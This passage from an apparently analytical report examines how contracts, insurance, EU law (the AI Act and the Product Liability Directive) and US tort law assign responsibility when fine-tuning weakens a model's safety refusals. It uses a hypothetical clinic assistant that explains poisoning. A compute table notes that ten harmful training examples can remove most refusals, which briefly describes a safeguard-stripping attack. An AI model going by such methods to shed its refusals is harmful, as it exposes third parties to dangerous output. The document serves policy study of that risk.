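The clinic software firm's contract with its developer can set who does the retention work and testing, and who pays for an accident. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, such parties would reach an efficient outcome no matter which of them the law first held liable. His best-known example is a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops. If a fence costs less than the crops it saves, the rancher will build it if the law makes ranchers pay for trampled crops, and otherwise the farmer will.

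In the clinic example, $40,000 of retention work prevents $200,000 of expected harm. If the law made the firm liable for all of that harm, the firm would do the work to protect itself. If the developer were liable instead, it would pay the firm to do the work. If the developer could get the same result for $5,000 by mixing its own safety data into the firm's training run, the two would agree on that instead. One of the companies would do the work under either rule, so the law would affect only which of them paid for it.

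Coase used the imaginary case of free bargaining to show how much depends on the cost of bargaining. The contracts that AI suppliers offer suggest that bargaining is expensive in this market.

### What suppliers promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers must judge whether the model's answers suit their purpose and whether a person should review them first. Anthropic provides the service "as is" and doesn't warrant that answers are accurate. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 has similar clauses, and Microsoft makes customers solely responsible for any application or AI agent they create with its services. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, add that its services are not meant for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

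None of these terms includes a promise that safety behaviour will survive fine-tuning. The fine-tuning clause in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* covers the customer's training data and permission to train, but not the safety of the resulting model. OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation, which would help the clinic firm only if the documentation included a promise about refusals after customization.

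Even a firm that won a claim against its supplier would recover little. Anthropic and OpenAI both limit most of their liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and both exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI makes an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), a record in an independent archive of companies' terms, shows that the January 2026 version of OpenAI's terms keeps this exception. If the clinic firm pays $60,000 a year for its model and loses $10 million in a disaster, it could recover at most 0.6% of the loss under the cap.

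The limits are lower still for services in preview. Anthropic caps its liability for a beta service at $1,000, and Google Cloud sets a general cap of $25,000 for its previews. Neither company offers an indemnity for these services. A customizer that tries a new fine-tuning service early would therefore have the least protection when people know least about how the service affects the model's refusals.

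These caps bind only the companies that agreed to them. A poisoned patient never accepted Anthropic's terms, so can still sue the developer for the full loss if the law gives the patient a claim.

### Copyright cover and cover for harm

An indemnity is a promise to pay for legal claims that outsiders bring against the other party. Large suppliers now routinely offer one for copyright claims. If a newspaper sues the clinic firm because its assistant reproduced an article, the supplier defends the firm and pays the damages, subject to conditions. Google Cloud gives customers this cover automatically, so a small firm gets it without hiring a lawyer to negotiate it.

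For harmful answers, the indemnities run in the opposite direction, from the customer to the supplier.

| Supplier | Supplier pays for | Customer pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Intellectual property claims | Claims related to the customer's data or to forbidden uses |
| OpenAI | Intellectual property claims | Claims related to the customer's applications, data or breaches of contract |
| Google | Intellectual property claims | Claims arising from the customer's data, applications or forbidden uses |
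| Microsoft | Intellectual property claims | Claims arising from high-risk use |

The Google entry is based on a summary by ConductAtlas, and the OpenAI entry on the May 2025 agreement. Microsoft's clause is the most severe. "High-risk" includes any use in which an error could cause death or serious injury, which could well describe an assistant that writes to patients about their medicines. The customer has to reimburse Microsoft, without a cap, even for claims that Microsoft was negligent in designing the service.

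Under Anthropic's terms, files that a customer uploads for fine-tuning count as the customer's content, and the customer must cover claims related to data it provided. So if a patient's family sued Anthropic and blamed the clinic's training messages, Anthropic could ask the firm to pay. Anthropic would have a weaker case if the family blamed Anthropic's own breach of the law, because the indemnity excludes claims to the extent they concern such a breach.

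However, an indemnity is worth only what the other party can pay. If a court ordered the clinic firm's developer to pay $10 million, the developer could recover at most the firm's $1.5 million in assets and would bear at least $8.5 million. A developer with many small customers therefore can't shift all its risk to them by contract, and has some reason to care whether they preserve refusals.

### Whether fine-tuning voids the cover

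Customizing a model does not necessarily end the copyright cover. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* excluded claims arising from "fine-tuning, customization, or modification" by anyone other than OpenAI. The 2025 agreement refers only to modification. The current service terms withdraw the cover for a model's answers if the customer had no right to use its fine-tuning files, which implies that a customer with that right can keep the cover. Microsoft covers customized models if the customer has sufficient rights to the data. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent they arise from the customer's modifications or data, so cover may depend on whether the offending passage came from the original training or the customer's.

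The cover also depends on the product. Google Cloud's extra indemnity covers Gemini and several other listed models when customers use generally available versions through its cloud service. The list includes none of Google's open-weight Gemma models, which include MedGemma. Amazon added three services to its own list in August 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *AWS Service Terms* (2026). Amazon's cover excludes claims over answers generated from infringing data that the customer supplied.

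Switching off safeguards is riskier. OpenAI withdraws its cover for answers if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant filtering or safety features, and Microsoft does so if the customer disabled or evaded content filters or other safety systems. It's unclear whether fine-tuning that accidentally weakens refusals would count. These clauses most naturally refer to filters and settings that a customer can turn off, and the clinic firm may not know that its model's refusals have weakened. Even if the clauses did apply, the firm would lose only its protection against copyright claims, since the cover never extended to poisonings.

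Suppliers probably treat the two risks differently because copyright claims often concern the data they trained on, and their filters can catch copied text. Harm from a medical assistant depends more on what the customer built and who uses it. That reasoning is weaker for refusals, because the developer built them into the model and customers can damage them even when using a fine-tuning service as intended.

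Open-weight licences offer customizers little protection. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 provides the model "as is", excludes Meta's liability, and requires users to indemnify Meta against claims arising from their use or distribution of the model. Mistral has released several models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits modification and disclaims warranties and nearly all liability. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 is a version of the equally permissive MIT licence that also requires very large commercial users to display the model's name. None of the three licences requires customizers to test whether the model has lost safety behaviour.

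### Why the parties don't bargain to a better split

The first obstacle is that small customers don't negotiate. A hospital chain may persuade a supplier to raise its liability cap, but the clinic firm clicks "I agree". Writing a special safety clause would take a lawyer on each side several hours, and the cost could exceed the developer's yearly profit from a small account. The supplier can also change the terms, as Anthropic can with 30 days' notice. According to SAMexpert, a software licensing consultancy, Microsoft dropped Copilot Studio, a tool for building custom assistants, from its copyright commitment in June 2026 without announcing it.

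Unequal bargaining power doesn't by itself prevent safety work that saves more than it costs. Even a developer that could dictate every term would want that work done, and would keep most of the gain. The greater problem is that the developer can't see what the firm does. If it offered a discount in exchange for careful training, the firm could take the discount without training carefully. The developer would find out only if it tested the finished model or somebody came to harm.

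Even with perfect observation, a contract between the developer and the firm would leave out the victims. Suppose courts would never hold the developer liable, which American law leaves uncertain. Victims whom the firm couldn't afford to compensate would then bear $170,000 of the expected harm that retention work prevents. They would gladly help pay for that work, but nobody knows in advance who they are. The developer and the firm can therefore reach a deal that is efficient for the two of them but bad for everyone else. The law can partly correct this by imposing duties that no contract can waive, as European law does.

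### A clause that could assign the work

Existing copyright terms offer a model for a better clause. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* require customers of its configurable services to test their products for copied material and fix any significant, continuing problem. Customers keep a report of the results, which they must give to Microsoft if they want it to defend a claim. When Microsoft adds a requirement for an existing service, customers normally have six months to comply.

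A developer could use the same method for safety. For the clinic firm, the clause might run as follows:

> Before each release, the customizer will run the agreed safety test on the original and customized models and send the developer both results, with a description of the training data and settings. If the customized model's rate of harmful answers is more than two percentage points above the original's, the customizer will not release it until it has been repaired. The developer will supply safety examples for the repair, and the customizer will pay for retraining and review. The developer may repeat the test, and will reduce the annual fee by $15,000 for each year in which every release passes.

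Suppose the original model gives harmful answers to 8 of 500 dangerous requests (1.6%), and the customized model gives harmful answers to 60 (12%). The firm has to repair the customized model. The developer can supply its own examples at almost no cost. The firm knows which replies its clinics need and can have a clinician review them.

The developer's $15,000 discount raises the firm's gain from the work from $30,000 to $45,000, which is $5,000 more than the work costs. If courts would make the developer pay whatever the firm couldn't, the work also cuts the developer's expected losses by 2% of $8.5 million, or $170,000, leaving it $155,000 better off after the discount. If courts would not hold the developer liable, it gains only some protection for its reputation and would probably refuse to give the discount.

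The clause could instead treat the test report as a warranty, letting the developer claim damages if the report proved false. The threat of damages would do little to deter a firm that a disaster would bankrupt anyway. Losing the discount is a better sanction because it doesn't depend on the firm's assets, and the developer can impose it before anybody gets hurt. Audit rights are easy to use when the developer hosts the model and can run the test itself, but with downloaded weights the developer would need the firm's cooperation.

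A developer may still have a legal reason to avoid such a clause. If a report shows that a customer's medical assistant explains how to poison people, and the developer receives it but does nothing, the report could become evidence against the developer. Clinics that know about the problem could ask for the same test results in their own contracts with the firm.

### Insurance in 2026

The clinic firm could also pay an insurer to take the risk, though ordinary policies may not cover it. A general liability policy typically covers bodily injury. However, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an even wider AI exclusion for professional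 and directors' liability policies. Policies for technology companies' professional mistakes often exclude bodily injury as well, so a firm with both kinds of policy could still be uninsured for a poisoning.

Some companies offer insurance specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, Armilla, a company that assesses AI models, launched a liability policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. That same year, the start-up AIUC began combining insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. These insurers examine the model itself, whereas a conventional insurer may rely on a questionnaire.

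Armilla's policy can pay when a model performs worse than it did in its initial assessment. This resembles a regression test with a different baseline. If the insurer first assesses the clinic firm's assistant after fine-tuning, the baseline already lacks any refusals that the training removed. Later retraining could cause a measurable drop, or produce a version that the insurer didn't agree to cover. Insurers publish too little pricing information to show whether a fine-tuned model costs more to insure than an unmodified one.

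### Whether premiums pay for safety work

In principle, an insurer can reward retention work with a lower premium. If the firm buys $1.5 million of cover, enough to protect its assets, the fair premium before the insurer's expenses and profit is $45,000 (3% of the cover) without the work and $15,000 with it. The $30,000 saving equals what the firm would have gained from the work without insurance, and is still less than the $40,000 the work costs.

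With $10 million of cover, the premium falls from $300,000 to $100,000, and the firm does the work. But a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy that much cover. If a customer or the law required it, even the lower premium might put the firm out of business.

Insurance encourages firms to preserve safety behaviour only if the insurer can tell careful firms from careless ones. If it charges both the same premium, a firm saves nothing by doing the work and has less reason to do it than it had without insurance, which economists call moral hazard. An insurer that doesn't test whether customized models still refuse harmful requests could therefore make the loss of safety behaviour more likely.

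Legal scholars disagree about how well insurers reduce risk in other industries. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Ben-Shahar and Logue describe how insurers do so through pricing, inspections and safety advice. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Abraham and Schwarcz are more sceptical, partly because insurers often lack good data and can protect themselves more cheaply by excluding a risk than by reducing it. The new AI exclusions fit the sceptical view.

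Cyber insurance gives a more hopeful precedent. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many insurers refused to cover companies that didn't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Insurers could check this with a simple question. They could ask customizers a question nearly as simple, whether they ran the same safety test before and after fine-tuning, although the answer means little unless the test suits the product. There seems to be no published evidence yet that AI insurance premiums or conditions have led any customizer to do more retention work.

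## Under European law, when does a customizer take on the developer's duties and liability?

Two European Union laws apply to customized models. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives companies duties to carry out before anyone is harmed, such as documenting a model or assessing its risks. The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) determines who must compensate people injured by a defective product. Because the two laws use different tests, the clinic software firm could have no duties as a model's maker under the AI Act but still owe full damages under the directive.

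The AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", roughly the company that develops a model or system and markets it under its own name. A model here means the trained weights, and a system means the product people use. The clinic firm is the provider of its assistant because it built that system. Whether it is also the provider of the underlying model depends on how much it changed the model.

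### The one-third rule

The Act doesn't specify how much a customizer must change a model to become a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) ("general-purpose AI model" is the Act's name for a foundation model) require a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the customizer's own training takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

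Developers often keep that figure secret. A customizer that can neither find it out nor estimate it uses a threshold of a third of $10^{25}$ operations if the original model is in the systemic-risk class, and a third of $10^{23}$ otherwise. Some commentary still has older numbers. For example, *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, discusses a draft that set the threshold for a general-purpose model at $10^{22}$, not $10^{23}$.

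For some large language models of the "dense" kind, which use all their parameters on every token, the Commission accepts the approximation

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $P$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in training. If the clinic firm fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, it uses

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{7} = 4.8 \times 10^{17} \text{ operations.}$$

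If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, it used $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations. The threshold is a third of that, $2.4 \times 10^{23}$, which is 500,000 times what the firm used. The firm would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it. At the processor speed and price in the earlier cost example, the firm's actual fine-tuning costs about $2, and reaching the threshold would cost about $1 million. The lower fallback threshold is still nearly 70,000 times what the firm used.

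The Commission knows that few customizers qualify now and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. In its FAQ, it presents the high threshold as a way to let most companies build on existing models without excessive regulation. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

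A customizer that crosses the threshold may still not have to do any retention work. Its duties cover only the change it made. It must document the modification and the new training data, and have a copyright policy for that data. The documentation includes test results, but the customizer doesn't have to reach any particular score. Only providers of systemic-risk models must test for systemic risks and reduce them, and a customizer that crosses the threshold with such a model takes on those duties too. Training the model in the example took about a fourteenth of the computing at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so provider status would mostly mean paperwork for the clinic firm.

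### Why computing is a poor measure of lost safety

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more computing. It expects that anyone who uses a third of the original computing will also have used a lot of new data and changed the model noticeably. That is reasonable for capabilities and copyright, but the amount of computing indicates very little about changes to refusals.

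| Training on an 8-billion-parameter model | Operations | Share of the threshold | Possible effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples of 500 tokens, one pass | $2.4 \times 10^{14}$ | 1 in 1 billion | Removes most of them |
| The clinic firm's fine-tuning | $4.8 \times 10^{17}$ | 1 in 500,000 | Weakens them by accident |
| Preference training on 20,000 pairs | $1.3 \times 10^{18}$ | About 1 in 190,000 | Restores them |

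The effects come from the experiments described earlier, some of which used other models. By this measure, the ten-example attack is 2,000 times smaller than the clinic firm's routine fine-tuning, and the repair is the largest of the three changes. Safety testing, however, doesn't count towards the threshold, because the Commission excludes computing used only to evaluate a model.

The Commission says in a footnote that who counts as the modifier depends on the case, and that control over the weights may be an important factor. In hosted fine-tuning, where a customer uploads data and the developer trains the model on its own servers, the developer might therefore be the modifier. The Commission treats later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's life cycle. Throughout that cycle, the provider must keep its documentation current and, for a systemic-risk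 model, keep assessing and reducing risks. A developer could therefore have to account for what its customers' fine-tuning does to the model, but the footnote does not settle this.

### High-risk products

The clinic firm could have heavier duties for its product than for its model. The AI Act classifies some systems as high-risk, including software for recruitment or credit assessment and many medical devices. Providers of these systems must manage risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Before a system goes on sale, they must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. The clinic firm would have these duties if its assistant were a medical device that needs outside certification. A tool that recommends doses to individual patients might be such a device, but one that only drafts replies about appointments probably isn't.

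Under Article 25, a company also becomes the provider of a high-risk system that someone else built if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that didn't have one. The amount of computing used doesn't matter. A modification is substantial if it wasn't foreseen in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's purpose.

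Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its human resources department then uses the software to judge existing staff for promotion, adds performance reviews and attendance data, and builds in analysis of candidates' videos. These changes probably make the retailer the provider. Regular retraining on the last twelve months of applications is harder to classify, although it may change how the software treats different demographic groups. A vendor update that replaces the underlying foundation model is also hard to classify.

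Whether a customizer takes on the developer's duties depends largely on which changes the vendor's first assessment anticipated. Schnurr points out that the vendor can either pay to assess a wide range of future changes or assess a narrow product and leave customers to pay for a new assessment when they change it.

The definition also doesn't cover some harmful changes. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital connects AI systems from several vendors. One vendor updates its surgical risk score, making it more accurate for elderly patients. Another vendor's system uses the score to trigger alarms on the ward, and it may now work less well because it was tuned to the old scores. Nobody has substantially modified either system under the definition.

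Scholars disagree about when using a general chatbot makes a company the provider of a high-risk system. Hacker and Holweg think this happens immediately when human resources staff use ChatGPT for initial screening of even a few candidates, whether or not people check the results. Schnurr finds the law less clear when staff use a general assistant to summarize or compare CVs, and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on these questions.

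When Article 25 makes a customizer the new provider, the original provider must help it comply. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But the original provider can avoid all of these duties, and leave the customizer with the whole cost of compliance, by clearly specifying in its terms that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

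A different paragraph of Article 25 fits the clinic firm better, because the firm builds its own system on another company's model. If the system is high-risk, the firm and its model supplier must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. This paragraph has no similar opt-out, and its exemption for suppliers of many free, open-source components doesn't cover suppliers of general-purpose models. The requirement is the closest European law comes to making developers support retention work, though the paragraph doesn't mention safety data or specify who pays for the help.

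None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new starting dates for the high-risk chapter, which includes Article 25: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The second group includes medical devices, as the National Law Review notes, so the clinic firm has at least 20 months before it would have to comply.

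The Omnibus comes close to setting a legal minimum for safety behaviour in one narrow area. It bans the sale of AI systems that foreseeably produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems have reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union names refusal training as one possible safeguard. A company that fine-tuned an image generator, accidentally weakened its refusals and sold it could break this rule regardless of how little computing the fine-tuning used. The Act has no similar ban for text assistants that explain how to poison someone.

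### Compensation after an injury

The Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law. A 1985 directive still covers older products, but its application to software is disputed. The new Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

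The clinic firm is the manufacturer of its assistant because it develops the product and sells it under its own name. It would be liable for a defect even if it had never fine-tuned the model. The foundation model is a component, and its developer is liable alongside the firm if a defect in the model made the assistant defective.

Fine-tuning matters more to a company that changes someone else's finished product and puts it back on the market. Hacker and Holweg explain that such a company becomes a manufacturer if the modification is substantial and made outside the original manufacturer's control. It isn't liable for defects in parts its modification didn't affect. A substantial modification also restarts the period, normally ten years, after which claims expire.

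If a developer fine-tunes a model for customers on the developer's own servers, a court could find that the change stayed within the developer's control. The developer would then find it hard to avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after it first supplied the model. That defence is much stronger when customers download the weights and fine-tune the model themselves, because the model still refused dangerous requests when they received it.

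A victim could answer that developers advertise their models for fine-tuning, and that a component is defective if ordinary, foreseeable use destroys its safety. Hacker and Holweg accept that a model's provider may be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alteration or misuse. No court has yet applied the new Directive to a fine-tuned model, so it is unclear which argument would win. The answer matters because the clinic firm alone could pay only a small part of the damages from a disaster.

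The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property, and the destruction or corruption of consumers' data. A poisoned patient could claim, and so could a poisoned relative who had never used the assistant. The Directive does not cover savings lost to a phishing email that the assistant wrote, defamation by the assistant, or its deletion of a company's database. Even in a poisoning case, the firm might cite the statement in the Directive's preamble that information is not a product. The victim would reply that the defect is in the software, which should have refused to answer.

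Defects in language models are hard to prove, so courts can order companies to disclose evidence and, in technically complex cases, can presume a defect or a causal link, which the company can then try to disprove. Hacker and Holweg advise companies to keep thorough records for this reason. A customizer that never compared its model with the original would have little evidence to use in its defence.

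The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned model is therefore not liable for its defects under the Directive. If the clinic firm builds a commercial product on that model, the firm is liable for those defects.

### A test that looks at consequences

Hacker and Holweg also object to using compute alone to decide who becomes a model provider under the AI Act, because a little fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour. One alternative is to treat all fine-tuning as substantial until thorough tests show that the model's risks haven't materially changed. They consider this faithful to the Act but too burdensome for many small companies.

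Under one proposed hybrid test, the customizer becomes a provider if its modification exceeds the one-third compute threshold or if "consequence scanning", a structured review of how the change could affect everyone concerned, finds a major new risk. The review comes from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to rank possible failures by how severe, likely and detectable they are. Fine-tuning on hate speech or heavily biased data would count as a substantial modification however little computing it took, while fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data normally would not.

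This test would catch most deliberate attacks, but it might miss the clinic firm. Someone who reads several thousand polite messages about appointments and prescriptions will probably see no major risk in them. Hacker and Holweg recognize that small changes can have unexpected effects, but a review can find those effects only by testing the finished model, which brings back much of the expense they wanted to avoid. Their examples also leave the firm's position unclear, because Hacker and Holweg normally treat light fine-tuning as insubstantial but say that adapting a model to a different application can be substantial.

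Hacker and Holweg's treatment of preference training could even discourage firms from repairing safety behaviour. They generally regard such training as a substantial modification unless testing shows that the model's risks are stable. A firm that used it to restore lost refusals might therefore take on more duties than one that left the damage alone. The firm could argue that its modification was insubstantial because it reduced the most important risks, which Hacker and Holweg accept as a reason, but it would have to pay for the evidence.

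They also propose intermediate duties for customizers, who now have either full provider duties or none. Customizers that make substantial changes would carry out a proportionate risk evaluation before release, while those making minor changes would only review the likely consequences and document the change. Their wider plan includes testing the original and modified models together.

### Should a new provider also be a new manufacturer?

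Hacker and Holweg want the two laws to use one definition of substantial modification, so that a "new provider" under the AI Act is also a "new manufacturer" under the Directive. They argue that the Directive takes its definition from product safety law where such law sets a threshold, and that the AI Act's definition should prevail because the Act is a more specific product safety law than the general rules for consumer products. A company could then determine its status under both laws with a single assessment, and any company that regulators treat as a model's new provider would also count as its manufacturer when people harmed by the model seek compensation.

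Whether a customizer becomes a new manufacturer depends heavily on how courts define substantial modification. If they borrowed the European Commission's one-third rule, almost no company would become one by fine-tuning someone else's model. But the Commission states that its guidelines apply only to the AI Act, which gives courts a good reason not to borrow the rule. Under the general product safety rules, the test is whether an unforeseen change altered the hazard or increased the risk, which fits a loss of refusals much better.

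The legal argument is also weaker for ordinary models than for high-risk systems. The AI Act's definition compares a modified system with its original conformity assessment, but Schnurr observes that general-purpose systems usually have none, so the general rule seems more natural for them. The two laws also have different purposes. A legislator can reasonably exempt a small firm from paperwork and still hold it liable for injuries it causes, and Hacker and Holweg themselves think that liability should not depend on a company's size.

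When the developer and the customizer might both be responsible, one proposal is to compare the original model with the customized one. If the original doesn't give the harmful answer in a statistically significant share of cases, only the customizer would be liable. If both the original model and the modification contributed to the harm, the victim can claim the full amount from either company.

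Failures to refuse can rarely be divided so neatly between the two companies, because even good models sometimes fail. In the earlier contract example, the original model gave harmful answers to 8 of 500 dangerous requests and the customized one to 60. Fine-tuning accounts for 52 of the 60 failures, or 87%. Holding both companies liable for the full amount would protect victims of a small customizer, and a court could use the same figures to assign 87% of the bill to the customizer and 13% to the developer. But making a developer pay for all the damage because its original model had a 1.6% failure rate would be harsh, especially if the customizer had no money to repay it.

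### The liability law that the EU dropped

People with claims outside the Directive, such as the victim of the phishing email, must rely on national law, under which they usually have to prove that a company was at fault. In Germany's *Autocomplete* case (2013), the Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it knew that its search suggestions were violating someone's rights. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply similar reasoning to companies that customize language models. They also expect courts to use the AI Act's duties as a guide to reasonable care, even for some products outside the high-risk class.

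In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make these claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Hacker and Holweg suspect that it acted hastily in the name of simplification. They want the proposal revived because victims will struggle to prove fault when several companies have worked on one model.

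Incidents involving AI agents reopened the debate in 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute describes how members of the European Parliament, including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, pointed to gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, maintained that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents.

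That debate is mostly about large developers and harm that their agents cause, sometimes during testing before release. A law written for those cases might do little about customizers. The power to order disclosure would be the most useful part of the old proposal for the victim of the phishing email, provided it reached beyond high-risk systems. Only the customizer and the developer are likely to have test results that show whether the model, before fine-tuning, would have refused to write the email.

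## Under American law, who pays when a customized model does harm?

American courts would decide a claim against the clinic software firm mainly under tort law, the rules that judges in each state have developed for compensating injured people. No federal statute divides liability between a model's developer and a company that fine-tunes it. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who pays for damage caused by AI agents or how careful their makers must be.

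Suppose a patient asks the clinic's assistant how to poison a relative, gets a usable answer and follows it. The original model refused that request, but the firm's fine-tuning accidentally removed the refusal. The relative's family sues both companies for $10 million. In one version of the case, the developer had warned customers that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals and told them to run the same safety test before and after, while in the other it gave no warning.

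### Careless companies and defective products

To win in negligence, the family must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the death. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in 1947. A precaution is reasonable if its cost $B$ is less than the probability of harm $P$ times the loss $L$:

$$B < PL$$

In the running example, $40,000 of retention work prevents $200,000 of expected harm. Under Hand's test, the firm was negligent in skipping that work, even though skipping it was profitable.

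If nobody warned the firm, its best defence is that a small software company had no reason to expect polite messages about prescriptions to damage a model's refusals. A warning makes that argument very weak and strengthens the developer's position. Qi and colleagues published their results in October 2023, so a developer that gave no warning left out an easy precaution against a known risk.

Product liability covers products with a manufacturing error, a bad design or an inadequate warning. American courts disregard a company's care mainly in cases about manufacturing errors, though people often call all product liability "strict liability". In design cases, most courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, which is close to a negligence test. As an alternative design, the family could point to the same assistant trained with safety examples mixed in.

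The family must also persuade the court that the assistant is a product. The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that software isn't a tangible good and so can't be subject to strict product liability. The judge let the claim proceed to the extent that it concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it.

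She also declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis of that question cursory. The ruling is a limited precedent because the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and one trial court doesn't bind others. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury tested the claims.

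In the clinic case, the judge's distinction between an app's defects and its ideas would lead to the same dispute as in Europe, over whether the harm came from the model's failure to refuse or from the information it gave.

### When a customer removes the guard

The closest precedents on modification involve machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that a manufacturer isn't liable for a design defect when someone substantially modifies a safe product after the sale. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a 17-year-old lost his hand in a grocery's meat grinder after someone had removed its guard. The same court held that the manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn. A jury assigned 5% of the companies' responsibility to the manufacturer and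 95% to the grocery.

These cases suggest that a developer in New York could defeat the design claim in both versions of the clinic example but would face a warning claim if it had given no warning. Courts in many other states are less generous to manufacturers and ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the modification. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service can hardly deny that it foresaw fine-tuning. Unlike the employer in *Robinson*, which knew that it had cut a hole in the gate, the clinic firm doesn't know that any safeguard is missing.

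The company could also point to the poisoner's crime in its defence, because courts sometimes hold that a deliberate crime breaks the causal link between a company's carelessness and the harm. That defence is weak when the precaution was meant to prevent exactly that crime. Developers train models to refuse requests like the poisoner's because they expect people to make them, so the misuse is foreseeable.

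A warning may not protect a developer from liability. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a manufacturer that can reasonably design a danger out of a product can't rely on a warning instead. A developer that hosts fine-tuning, and could have mixed a few hundred safety examples into a customer's training run, is vulnerable to this argument. The argument is much weaker against a developer that only published its weights.

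### Suppliers of components

*Garcia* is also relevant to the developer's liability for supplying one part of a product that another company built. Garcia sued Google as well, alleging that the model behind Character.AI originated there. Under the rule the court applied, a component supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

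The court said merely using technology similar to what Google had made public wouldn't make Google a supplier. But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and supplied computing without which the app "wouldn't be a product", and the judge found this sufficient. She contrasted it with an earlier case in which designing car seats together with the carmaker didn't count as substantial participation. Google told reporters it didn't create, design or manage the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

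To hold the clinic's developer liable, the family would have to argue, as in the European cases, that a model is defective if ordinary fine-tuning destroys its refusals. The participation rule may be easier to meet if the developer ran the fine-tuning on its own servers. If the firm downloaded the weights and trained them alone, the developer took no part in the fine-tuning.

The court in *Garcia* also let an aiding-and-abetting claim proceed. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and ignoring warning signs isn't enough. A developer that received failed safety test results from the firm and kept serving the model would be much closer to having that knowledge than one that never asked for a test.

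### When one defendant can't pay

Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full damages from any company that shares responsibility, whereas under several liability each company pays only its own share. Many states have limited joint and several liability, and Florida, where Garcia sued, mostly abolished it in 2006.

The firm has $1.5 million in assets. Suppose a jury would assign 13% of the fault to a developer that gave no warning and none to a developer that warned clearly.

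| Version of the case | Developer pays | Firm pays | Family receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, joint and several | $8.5 million | $1.5 million | $10 million |
| No warning, several only | $1.3 million | $1.5 million | $2.8 million |
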